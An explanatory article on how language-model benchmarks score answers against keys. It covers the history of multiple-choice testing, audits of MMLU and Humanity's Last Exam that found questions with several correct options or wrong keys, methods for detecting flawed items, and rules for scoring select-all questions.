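# Single-answer and multiple-answer questions in the evaluation of language models

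## How language models are scored against an answer key

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure what these models can do. A benchmark consists of a fixed collection of questions or tasks, which every model takes under the same conditions, and a rule for scoring the replies. Many of these rules depend on an answer key, which records the answers that earn credit on each question.

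An answer key usually holds one answer per question. This works well for a question about the chemical symbol for gold, but less well for one about how to treat a patient or repair a machine, where several answers may be good and competent people choose differently. Testers can allow for this in two ways, which measure different things. They can require the model to find every correct answer, which suits a task like listing every computer infected with a virus, where missing one means failure. Or they can accept any correct answer, which suits a task like getting a website running again, where one working method is enough.

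### Items, keys and formats

Test-writers call a single question, together with its options if it has any, an item. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, give this example: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" The options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity, and the answer key marks energy as correct. The other options are distractors, wrong answers that should look plausible to someone with a weak grasp of physics. In symbols, the item consists of a question *q* and a set of choices *C*. The keyed answer is one member *a* of *C*, and the distractors are the remaining choices, *C* \ {*a*}.

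A tester puts the question and the lettered options into the model's prompt and asks for a letter. A short script finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and the average over all questions is the model's accuracy. With earlier models, testers usually had the model score each option separately and took the highest-scoring one as its answer. According to Balepur and colleagues, Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that a prompt containing the question and all the options was easy to score and closer to how people take exams, and this format soon became standard.

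A select-all item has several correct options, and the model must choose all of them and no others for full credit. A free-reply item, which education researchers call constructed response, has no options. A tester can often make one by deleting the options from a multiple-choice item. The heat question still works well without its options, but "Which of these is a mammal?" does not, because "these" no longer refers to anything.

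Free replies are harder to mark. Under a rule called exact match, a script gives credit only when the reply is identical to the key. If the key is "energy", the script will reject "They are all kinds of energy", which is a correct reply to the heat question. One alternative is to have a second language model compare the reply with a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this method answer matching.

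Simple right-or-wrong measures remain common. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks. Nine of the fourteen entries in its table for general language ability list accuracy or exact match among their measures. Most of the others score generated text or dialogue, which can't be checked against a short answer key.

### How one keyed answer became the norm

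Tests with a single keyed answer are older than computers. In the nineteenth century, American schools moved from oral recitation to written examinations, and a person had to read and judge each paper. Frederick Kelly, an educator in Kansas, wrote a dissertation on how unreliable teachers' marks were. Kelly wanted marks that did not vary with the marker and testing that took less time. In 1915 Kelly published the Kansas Silent Reading Test. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, reproduce two of its items as among the first multiple-choice questions published. In one, pupils drew a line around the fruit with the thinner peel, "apples" or "oranges". In the other, they chose "red", "see" or "come" to fill a gap in a sentence.

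Scoring against an answer key required questions with no room for argument. Davidson, in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, quotes a sample exercise in which pupils had to circle "each animal that is useful on the farm" from a list of cow, tiger, rat and wolf. The instructions gave cow as the answer and added, "No other answer is right." A pupil who underlined the word instead of circling it got no credit. The word "each" would suit a question with several right answers, but this list contained only one. If the tiger were replaced with a horse, the same wording would make a select-all question.

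The multiple-choice format spread through the army. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, a committee of psychologists under Robert Yerkes developed an intelligence test, the Army Alpha, for testing recruits in large groups. A few parts required a written answer, such as the sum of 30 men and 7 men, but most were multiple choice. The psychologists reported that they had examined 1,726,966 men in the programme. School systems quickly adopted group tests after the war.

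Multiple-choice testing then spread to university admissions. The College Board, an association of American colleges, had run essay examinations since 1901, but by the 1920s its member schools were complaining that the scoring was subjective. Carl Brigham, who had worked on the Army Alpha, adapted it into the Scholastic Aptitude Test, or SAT, which the Board adopted in 1926. According to Clauser and colleagues, the test had 315 multiple-choice questions and lasted 97 minutes. Machines could soon score the papers. According to Hack Education's *multiple choice testing machines* (2015), a physics teacher named Reynold Johnson experimented in the early 1930s with a machine that detected pencil marks and compared them with an answer key. IBM launched a commercial version in 1937.

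Early researchers in language processing took multiple-choice questions from human exams because a program seemed to need real understanding to answer them. In 2013 a benchmark called MCTest paired short fictional stories with multiple-choice questions. MMLU, a widely used benchmark across many subjects, includes questions from graduate admissions and medical licensing exams. Balepur and colleagues found that multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Those figures describe the tests of 2023 and 2024, but Chandak and colleagues found that developers were still reporting multiple-choice scores for new leading models in 2025. They say the format is attractive because marking is fast, objective and easy to automate.

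The term "objective" applies only to the marking. Kelly moved the judgement from the teacher who read the paper to the person who wrote the key. Two clerks or two scoring scripts using the same key will award the same marks, even if the key is wrong.

### What a single-answer key assumes

Chandak and colleagues define A(Q) as the set of finite texts that a model could produce and that correctly answer a question *Q*. Grading a reply *R* means deciding whether *R* belongs to A(Q). They assume that every reply is definitely true or false, so every reply is either in the set or outside it. That assumption is often unrealistic for practical questions, where it works better to define A(Q) as the acceptable-answer set, which contains every answer that a competent judge would accept, whether or not the key lists it.

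If only one text counts as a correct answer to a question, a script can grade responses by comparing strings, as some older reading-comprehension benchmarks did. Usually, many texts are correct. In mathematics, 1/2, 0.5 and 3/6 are the same number, and programs that apply the rules of algebra can treat them as equal. Answers in ordinary language have too many paraphrases to list.

Paraphrases are a different problem from rival answers. "Energy" and "they are all kinds of energy" are two wordings of one answer, whereas "charge drivers to enter" and "close some streets to cars" are different answers to a question about reducing traffic in a city centre, so better paraphrase detection would not match one to the other. Counting all the wordings of an answer as one member of A(Q) is clearer, because the size of the set is then the number of different answers the question admits.

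A multiple-choice item avoids having to list the whole set. The writer takes one answer from inside A(Q) and adds distractors from outside it. Write *O* for the set of options. A single-answer key is then sound if

|A(Q) ∩ *O*| = 1,

that is, if exactly one acceptable answer is among the options, and the key names it. This can come about because the question has only one acceptable answer in the first place. It can also come about because the question has several and the writer has offered just one. Take "Which of these is a prime number below 10?" The acceptable answers are 2, 3, 5 and 7. With the options 4, 6, 7 and 9, the key "7" is perfectly good. With the options 3, 4, 7 and 9 the same key is wrong, because a model that picks 3 gets no credit for a correct answer.

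Anyone can check the answer key for a question about prime numbers, but this is harder for a question about human feelings. Balepur and colleagues reproduce a commonsense item about Ash, who failed a test, retook it and did well. The options for how Ash will feel are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The key credits "accomplished", but people who rated the options found a different one most plausible. The item's writer claimed, probably without noticing, that no competent reader would accept the distractors.

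A writer can try to fix such an item by asking for the *best* answer. That narrows A(Q) to the answers a judge would accept as best, but it commits the writer to the stronger claim that the keyed answer ranks above the other answers. This claim is hard to defend when the choice is between "relieved" and "proud". Offering options also changes the task from producing an answer to choosing one, which is central to the case for replacing multiple choice altogether.

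### One question written as three items

In a constructed example, a company's database server is failing. It reports disk errors, and customers' orders have started to go missing. An up-to-date standby copy of the database is running on a second machine. The engineer on duty is considering six possible first steps.

- A: Switch customers over to the standby server.
- B: Delete the database's transaction logs to free some disk space.
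- C: Stop new orders and copy the data to a healthy disk.
- D: Keep restarting the failing server until the errors stop.
- E: Install a major software upgrade on the failing server.
- F: Restore last month's backup over the current data.

A and C are sound. A gets the company trading again immediately, while C protects the data before the disk gets worse but pauses sales. The other four are wrong. B destroys records that the engineer may need for recovery, F erases a month of orders, D puts more strain on a failing disk, and E adds a second thing that can go wrong.

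A tester can turn this into three different items by changing only the instruction and the key. The table shows how three replies score on each item. The select-all version uses exact match, and the other two give one mark for a keyed choice.

| Version | Instruction | Key | Reply "A" | Reply "C" | Reply "A and C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Choose the correct first step | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
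| Select-all | Choose every sound first step | A and C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-acceptable | Choose one sound first step | A or C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The single-answer version is faulty because two of its options are acceptable and the key credits only one. A model that answers "C", a sound choice, gets the same score as a model that chooses to delete the logs. The tester could fix the item by replacing C with another bad option. The key "A" would then be correct, although copying the data would still be a sound first step in a real server room.

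Both of the other versions are fair, but they measure different abilities. A model must judge all six steps correctly to earn the mark on the select-all item. On the any-acceptable item it only needs to find one good step, which is closer to the engineer's actual situation, and it can do so without judging the rest. The reply "A and C" earns nothing on that item because the instruction allowed one choice. The two keys contain the same letters, so a data file that records the key as "A, C" doesn't show whether the comma means "and" or "or". A tester who knows which answers are acceptable must still decide how many of them to require.

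A(Q) is likely to grow if the options are removed. An engineer might reasonably begin by calling in the database specialist, which was not one of the options, so a key containing only A and C would not cover it.

### Validity, reliability and difficulty

Suppose 100 models take the single-answer version, and 55 choose A, 40 choose C and 5 choose something else. Testers commonly express an item's difficulty as the share of test-takers who get it right. Here that share is 55%, so the item looks moderately hard. Under the any-acceptable key, which accepts both A and C, the same replies would give 95%, and the item would look easy.

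Reliability is how consistent a score would be if the tester repeated the test with other items, graders or runs. If the 100 models answer again and 54 or 56 choose A, the result is stable from run to run. The fault in the key doesn't affect this stability, because the script applies the same key every time.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. If the tester reports that only 55% of the models can choose a sound first step, the report is false, because 95 of them did. The narrower claim that 55% chose A is true, but few people would want to know it. Clauser and colleagues describe how measurement specialists came to treat validity as a structured argument for the conclusions people draw from scores.

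They also describe a wartime study that shows how much a test's validity can vary with its use. The US Army Air Forces sent about 1,050 men into pilot training without regard to their scores on the qualifying tests. The scores predicted very well who would finish. Two-thirds of the men in the top two of nine score bands completed the training, compared with fewer than 3% of those in the bottom two. The gap between high and low scorers was more than twenty to one for completing training, but less than two to one for accidents due to pilot error. The combat records were incomplete, and the researchers could not show that men with higher scores did better in combat.

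## Finding out whether a question has more than one right answer

A tester has to find out how many acceptable answers a question has before deciding how to score it. The server question came with its two sound steps already marked, but nobody has done this for the questions on a real test. The question's writer knows which answer went into the key but has rarely searched for others.

A tester can start by having several people who know the subject answer the question separately, without seeing the key or the options. They then judge each option on its own as acceptable or not, because if they only had to pick one, they could stop at the first good option and never mention the second. Their own answers are a sample of the acceptable-answer set, and the tester can classify the question by how those answers relate to one another.

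### Six kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in many wordings | What is half of 15? ("7.5", "7½", "seven and a half") | Could someone accept one reply and reject another without contradicting themselves? If not, the replies are one answer. |
| Several answers, all required | Which computers on this network carry the virus? | Leave one answer out. If the reply now fails, all of them are required. |
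| Several answers, each sufficient | How can we get this website running again? | Try one answer alone. If it does the job, one is enough. |
| One best among acceptable answers | Two drugs would cure this infection. Which should a patient with weak kidneys take? | Have judges rank the answers separately. If they put the same one first for the same reason, it is the best. |
| Depends on an unstated assumption | At what age may a person buy alcohol? | Add the missing fact, here the country. If the disagreement disappears, the question was incomplete. |
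| Experts or values differ | Should a frail 90-year-old have a risky operation that might let her walk again? | Give the judges all the facts and each other's reasons. If they still disagree, the question has no agreed answer. |

The order of the tests matters. The wording test comes first, because two phrasings of one answer can be mistaken for different answers. The missing-fact test comes next. The answer to the question about alcohol depends on the country, so a key that accepted either "18" or "21" would give a model credit for telling an American the British age. Once the judges are working from the same facts, the tester can ask whether one answer is enough, whether all are needed or whether one is best.

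Different wordings of the same answer can cause grading errors, even in simple arithmetic. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe a question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, about the price of some ice creams. The automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a multiple-choice question, two wordings of the same answer can both be options. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found a logic question in MMLU that treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect. Both formulas mean "F and L and not C", so two of the options are right.

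Questions in law and medicine often omit a fact that the answer depends on. MMLU's professional law questions are based on American law but don't state this, and they don't clearly distinguish between jurisdictions. Truong and colleagues' medical reviewers found questions about the "second most common" of something, where the answer varies by place and year. Sometimes the missing fact is the source. Gema and colleagues checked a question about the perceived corruption of Ethiopia's political parties in 2013 and found that two reputable sources gave conflicting answers. Naming a survey in the question would settle it.

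Some disputes over the right answer can't be settled by adding facts. Truong and colleagues report that some reasoning questions in ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai school and investment exams, depend on cultural norms and have no single correct answer. In MedQA, which comes from medical board exams, some options are so close that experts would have to debate best practice to choose between them.

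For the hardest questions, nobody can write down the acceptable answers in advance. Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists the requirements for a well-structured problem, beginning with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution. An architect who starts designing a house has no such criterion, because the client's wishes become clear only as the design takes shape. Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and that the architect makes progress by breaking the job into smaller, better-structured problems. A tester can similarly take a task that has no answer key, such as "Design a house for this family," and ask smaller questions within it that have one, such as "Will this beam carry this load?"

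### What the audits counted

The largest careful check of a multiple-choice benchmark covers MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts working with Gema and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, or 5,700 questions, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether none, one or several of the options were correct, and finally whether the answer key named the correct one. When they could find a question's original source, they compared the source's answer with the key.

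Weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. An appendix divides this figure by type:

| Type of error | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Several correct options | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Questions with several correct options therefore make up about a quarter of the errors. The experts found 11 among the 100 professional law questions and none in most other subjects. Because professional law is MMLU's largest subject, with 1,534 questions, those 11 account for nearly four-fifths of the 1.54%. The sample of 100 doesn't rule out a true share in law of 6% or 19%, which would make the share for MMLU as a whole about 1% or 2.4%.

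In virology, by contrast, the main problem was wrong answer keys. Of the 100 questions the experts checked, 57 had errors, including 33 with wrong keys and only 4 with several correct options. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many virology questions are debatable, since most of the errors came from bad copying or bad answers.

The experts didn't always agree on what counted as an error. Three of them labelled the same questions in five subjects. Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.96 for formal logic but 0.64 for human sexuality.

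Reported error rates are much higher on harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields. The organisers kept questions that leading models had failed and excluded open-ended or subjective ones (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, then checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

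Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, later made its own check and arrived at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Scale AI measured how often experts disagreed with the exam's answer, while FutureHouse looked for published evidence against it. Neither check measured how many questions have a second good answer.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The models fail all 5 questions with wrong keys, because their correct answers don't match the keys, and they fail 19 of the sound questions. The organisers keep those 24 questions, of which 5, or 21%, have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions.

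In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times as a further check. In all, 668 questions passed this first stage unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and another group made the final decision. They repaired 1,143 questions and left 689 as uncertain.

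Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so the nearly three-quarters of the exam that did not pass was not necessarily all wrong. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which graders never look at. The test scores give a better idea of how many errors mattered. After the repairs, most of the models gained 8 to 10 points on the full exam and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that these questions made up about a quarter of those scored.

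Their list of 19 defects has no category for a question with several good answers. Such a question might fall under missing information, an ambiguous statement or an incomplete answer. Incorrect answers made up about 70% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

An answer recorded as incorrect can be right under an assumption that the question leaves out. One question in the exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was what fraction of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can round the same calculation in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, and recorded the old key as an incorrect answer. The question would have had one right answer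 if it had specified either "in exact arithmetic" or "on real hardware".

Most of the reported faults in GSM8K concern the wording of answers. Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30 of the first 100 questions, but 93% of the problems were in the grading, like the rejected "$7.00". Only about one of the 100 questions was ambiguous, and about one had a wrong key. Saying that 30% of GSM8K is invalid would be accurate by their definition but misleading about the questions themselves.

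Commonsense questions are a better place to look for rival answers. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible the answer options were for 250 questions from two benchmarks. People rated each option independently, so more than one could get a high rating. For more than 20% of the questions, the highest-rated option was not the one in the key. The question about how Ash felt after retaking a test is of this type. A high rating doesn't prove that a distractor is correct, since people can find a false statement plausible. But these questions ask what a person would probably feel or do, and there is little evidence for that beyond what people find plausible.

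### How a second good option lowers the score

Suppose that a share *r* of the questions each have two equally good options, and that the key credits only one of them. A perfect solver gets all the other questions right, which earns 1 − *r*. On the questions with two good options, the solver picks between them at random and matches the key half the time, which earns *r*/2. The average score is therefore

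(1 − *r*) + *r*/2 = 1 − *r*/2.

Suppose 10% of the questions (*r* = 10%) have two good options, but the answer key accepts only one. A perfect solver that picks between the good options at random would average 95%. If each of those questions had three good options, the average would fall to 93.3%.

A wrong key lowers the ceiling twice as much as a second good option does, because a perfect solver never chooses the wrongly keyed answer. If a share *w* of the questions have wrong keys, the ceiling becomes 1 − *r*/2 − *w*. For MMLU, with *r* at 1.54% and *w* at 1.42%, the ceiling is about 97.8%, before any loss from unclear questions or questions with no correct option. An audit therefore needs to report the two faults separately.

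Real models tend to favor certain kinds of answers rather than choosing at random. When a question has two right answers, one model may consistently pick the one the question-writer keyed, while another picks the alternative. With *r* at 10%, a perfect solver who always preferred the keyed option would score 100% and one who always preferred the other would score 90%, so a leaderboard would show a ten-point gap between two equally able models.

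Strong models lose the most from a second good option. Suppose a share *r* of the questions have a second good option, and a model knows the answer to a share *p* of all questions and guesses among four options on the rest. A guess matches the key a quarter of the time, whether or not another option is also good, so the flaw doesn't change the model's expected score when it guesses. When the model knows the subject and has to choose between two good options, it loses half a mark on average. The total loss averages *rp*/2 marks per question.

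With *r* at 10%, a model that can answer 40% of the questions without guessing loses 2 points, dropping from 55% to 53%. A model that can answer 96% loses 4.8 points, dropping from 97% to 92.2%. Mistakes in the key account for more than 60% of the stronger model's apparent errors and about 4% of the weaker model's, so reviewing the stronger model's errors would mostly reveal problems with the test rather than what the model can't do.

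Faulty questions can narrow the gaps between models' scores, as happened with the virology questions, although wrong answer keys were the main cause there. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 questions. They scored between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone, and one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, moved from sixteenth place to joint first.

The strongest models did not gain the most from the repairs to Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score beforehand, rose 7.8 points from 40.4%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rose 11.5 points from 24.9%. All the models were far from a perfect score, and their scores on the repaired questions were close together, between 43% and 52%. The stronger models had also already matched more of the faulty answer keys, so they had less to gain. The extra penalty for strong models matters most on tests they have nearly mastered.

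### Searching for faults with statistics and models

Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so researchers look for ways to find the suspicious ones first. Truong and colleagues use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. They start from the usual practice of summing up a model in one average score. If that average really captures everything the test can show about ability, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly must have the form

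P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *zⱼ*)),

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *zⱼ* is the question's difficulty. Psychologists call this the Rasch model. A more able model then has a better chance on every question, so success on one question should never go with failure on another. Truong and colleagues calculate how each question's results correlate with those of all the other questions, and send the ones with the lowest correlations to experts.

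The experts reviewed 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. The method works better with more varied models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They also tried three statistics on GSM8K and found that none flagged every known fault.

These statistics are better at finding wrong keys than at finding second good answers. When the key is wrong, strong models score close to zero while models that guess score 25%, so the correlation is negative and the question stands out. When there are two good options, strong models score about 50% and guessers still score 25%, so the correlation is positive and the question looks like an ordinary hard one. It stands out only if the strong models mostly choose the good option that isn't in the key.

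A tester can learn more by recording which option each model chose, as well as whether it was marked correct. If the strong models mostly agree on an option that isn't in the answer key, the key may be wrong. If they split between two options, both may be correct. A person still has to read the question, because strong models can make the same mistake.

Another approach is to ask a model whether a question is faulty. Gema and colleagues tried this with four models from 2024. Claude 3 Opus, given retrieved passages, did best. It caught up to 84% of the faulty questions, but most of the questions it flagged were not faulty. Newer models are much more useful. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of research-level mathematics questions written by 49 mathematicians. A model's review flagged 16 possible faults, and the writers revised 12 questions and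 removed 3. The paper also reports that Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath benchmark, revised 135 of its 350 problems and removed 12 (42% in total) after a review with AI help.

A model reviewer that only confirms the keyed answer is right is likely to miss a second good answer, so it should judge each option separately, as the human reviewers do. It also can't settle a question on which people's values differ, because its verdict is one more opinion.

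Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace all the distractors with city names, which should make the keyed answer obvious, and flag questions that models still get wrong. This often reveals a wrong key, because the keyed answer may look no better than the cities, but it can't reveal a second good option, because a city name has replaced it.

Their test also raises false alarms. Of 30 questions that it flagged across four benchmarks, 21 failed because of the replacement itself. Many of these asked which option was *not* an example of something, so every city was a correct answer. Song and Park also compared their results with MMLU-Redux on 373 shared questions, of which human experts had marked 9 as faulty. The city test found 2 of the 9, and adding a model's review raised this to 4, though 9 questions are too few to estimate the detection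 rate precisely.

### Rewriting, discarding or widening the key

Once a tester has confirmed that a question has several acceptable answers, they can rewrite the question, discard it, or widen the answer key. In the server example, the tester could rewrite the question as "Which step gets customers ordering again soonest?", which leaves switching to the standby server as the only answer. Alternatively, the tester could keep the original question and widen the key to accept copying the data as well.

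Rewriting is the best choice when the writer left out a fact by accident. Adding "under California law" to a question about tenancy restores what the writer meant to ask. But the new server question no longer tests whether an engineer can weigh lost sales against lost data, because it specifies which of the two matters.

Rewriting can also introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used judge models to check benchmarks against 19 rules that educators follow when writing multiple-choice questions. One of the benchmarks was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. The judge models flagged a distractor as correct in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions. One question asked how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct was "zero", and a new distractor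 was "does not change". Scores are lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, as its makers intended, but some of the difference comes from questions like this one.

The judge models agreed with people only moderately on such faults, so these percentages are estimates. The judges also put the rate for the original MMLU at 10%, far above the 1.54% that human experts found. The increase from one version to the other is more informative than either percentage alone, because the same judges assessed both.

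A revision of another benchmark, HellaSwag, cut the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4% but raised the share with grammatical mismatches from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues also had three models rewrite TruthfulQA questions to fix specified faults. Between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault, so repaired questions need the same checks as new ones.

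Discarding a question is quick and safe when nobody can interpret it. It does more harm when the question is good and only the answer key is wrong, and the losses are rarely even across subjects. Removing every question with several correct options from MMLU would eliminate about 11% of the professional law questions and almost none of the medicine questions.

Adding answers to the key keeps the original question and gives credit to people who answered it well. It suits questions where each answer is sufficient, if judges have checked every answer they add. It doesn't help when the question left out a fact, because each answer is right only under its own assumption. It also makes guessing easier, since two of four options now earn the mark. Where experts still disagree after seeing all the facts, some testers score responses against a panel's answers instead of choosing one side.

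Many benchmark-makers avoid the problem by accepting only questions with a unique answer. This makes scoring dependable but limits what the benchmark can measure. The Leipzig mathematicians had to write questions with a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer", such as a number or a formula. They could not ask for a proof, because a theorem can have many good proofs. A model can therefore do well by finding correct results, without showing that it can write a proof other mathematicians would accept.

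The same rule has a stronger effect on practical subjects, where a single answer is less common. Even in exam subjects, Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of one benchmark's questions when they removed the options and kept only those that still had one answer. Among the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that did not pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, they could usually decide whether the answer was right or wrong. Dropping all 689 uncertain questions would make the exam more dependable, but it would also tilt it towards the subjects where answers are easiest to check.

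## Writing and scoring select-all questions

The writer of a select-all question must decide how many options to offer, how many will be correct, whether to tell the model how many are correct, and whether to ask for a set of letters or a separate yes or no on each option. These decisions can change a score by 20 points or more without any change in what the model knows.

### Designing the question

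Adding options to a question lowers the strict score even when the extra options are no harder than the others, because each one adds a judgement that the model can get wrong. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It gets all of a six-option question right 74% of the time (0.95⁶), but all of a fifteen-option question only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Human exams tend to use short lists. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes exam guidelines at Göttingen in Germany that recommend five to eight options when students pick a set, and allow four to six statements when students mark each one true or false.

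The number of correct options should vary from question to question. If it is always two, a model can use that as a clue, and if it is never one, the test can't detect a model that habitually adds a second choice. In Göttingen's true-or-false questions, any number of statements can be true, including none.

Stating how many options are correct makes the question easier. With six options, there are 64 possible replies, counting the blank one, but only 15 ways to pick exactly two. The question also stops testing whether the model can decide when its list is complete, a skill that many real tasks need. For example, nobody tells a technician how many computers on a network have a virus.

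When a model replies with a set, the tester can't tell whether it rejected the other options or never considered them. Asking for a yes or no on each option removes this ambiguity, but only works if each option makes sense alone. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One question asked whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the models had to choose the passages that supported the answer from a list of ten. One passage gave Rubin's date of birth and another gave Sharapova's. When asked about each passage separately, no model gave "yes" a probability above 47% for either of these two. The low probabilities are defensible, since one date of birth doesn't show who is older.

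Kanzow and colleagues use a set for one question with very short options, and true-or-false for longer statements that a reader can judge one at a time. By that rule, 30 of the 48 set questions they reviewed should have been true-or-false questions.

### Six ways to score one reply

The server question has six options, and its key is {A, C}. Option A is to switch customers to the standby server, and option C is to stop new orders while copying the data. If a model replies {A, B}, it has correctly chosen A, missed C, and wrongly added B, which is to delete the transaction logs.

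*R* is the set of options in the reply, *K* is the set in the key and *n* is the number of options. Three counts are enough for all the common rules: the correct choices, *h* = |*R* ∩ *K*|; the false choices, *f* = |*R* \ *K*|; and the missed options, *m* = |*K* \ *R*|. For the reply {A, B}, all three counts are 1.

| Rule | Formula | {A, B} | {A} | Nothing | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if *f* = *m* = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
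| Precision | *h* / (*h* + *f*) | 1/2 | 1 | undefined | 1/3 |
| Recall | *h* / (*h* + *m*) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard index | *h* / (*h* + *f* + *m*) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Per-option credit | (*n* − *f* − *m*) / *n* | 4/6 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| Negative marking | *h* / (*h* + *m*) − *f*/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is the share of the model's choices that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct options that the model chose. The Jaccard index divides the number of correct choices by the number of options that appear in the reply or the key, which here are A, B and C. Per-option credit scores each of the six options separately. The model was right to include A and to leave out D, E and F, so it earns 4/6. This version of negative marking gives half a mark for each correct choice and deducts a quarter for each incorrect one, so the model earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

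Most of these rules give marks to replies that no examiner would want. Under per-option credit, a model that chooses nothing earns 4/6, the same as {A, B}, because it correctly leaves out the four bad steps. With fifteen options, two of them correct, a blank reply would earn 13/15, or 87%. A model can get full recall by choosing everything, and full precision by making one safe choice. The Jaccard index gives neither of these replies full marks, but it gives {A, B} the same 1/3 as a reply that chooses all six steps. Under exact match all of these replies score zero, but so does a model that finds only A, which gets the same mark as one that chooses everything.

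The quarter-mark penalty is the right size to stop a model from gaining by choosing everything, because the four false choices cancel the two correct ones. It also affects how cautious a model should be. If an option has a chance *p* of being correct, choosing it pays when

*p*/2 > (1 − *p*)/4,

which means when *p* is above 1/3. Under per-option credit the break-even point is 1/2. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores because one needs more confidence before it chooses, and neither can adjust unless the prompt states the rule.

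Penalties for wrong choices can greatly change scores. On one question in *INPRESS*, a survey of knowledge about invasive pressure monitoring, respondents averaged 0.82 when they earned credit for correct choices alone. The same answers averaged 0.16 with a deduction for wrong choices, because most respondents had chosen the right option along with some wrong ones.

### How exam researchers compared the rules

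Kanzow and colleagues rescored dental students' answers under 41 different rules. They used 1,931 answers to set questions, which stated the number of correct options, and 828 to true-or-false questions.

| Rule | Set questions | True-or-false questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.752 | 0.512 |
| Half-point scoring | 0.752 | 0.675 |
| Per-option credit | 0.899 | 0.861 |

The pass mark was 0.6. On the true-or-false questions, the same student answers averaged below it under exact match and far above it under per-option credit. The two columns come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that either format is harder.

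*The Relation Between Students’ Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* explains that half-point scoring gives one mark for a perfect reply and half a mark for a reply with a single mistake. This method raised the true-or-false average by 0.163, so about a third of the replies had exactly one mistake. It made almost no difference on the set questions, where mistakes usually come in pairs because a student who has to pick two options and gets one wrong has also missed a right one.

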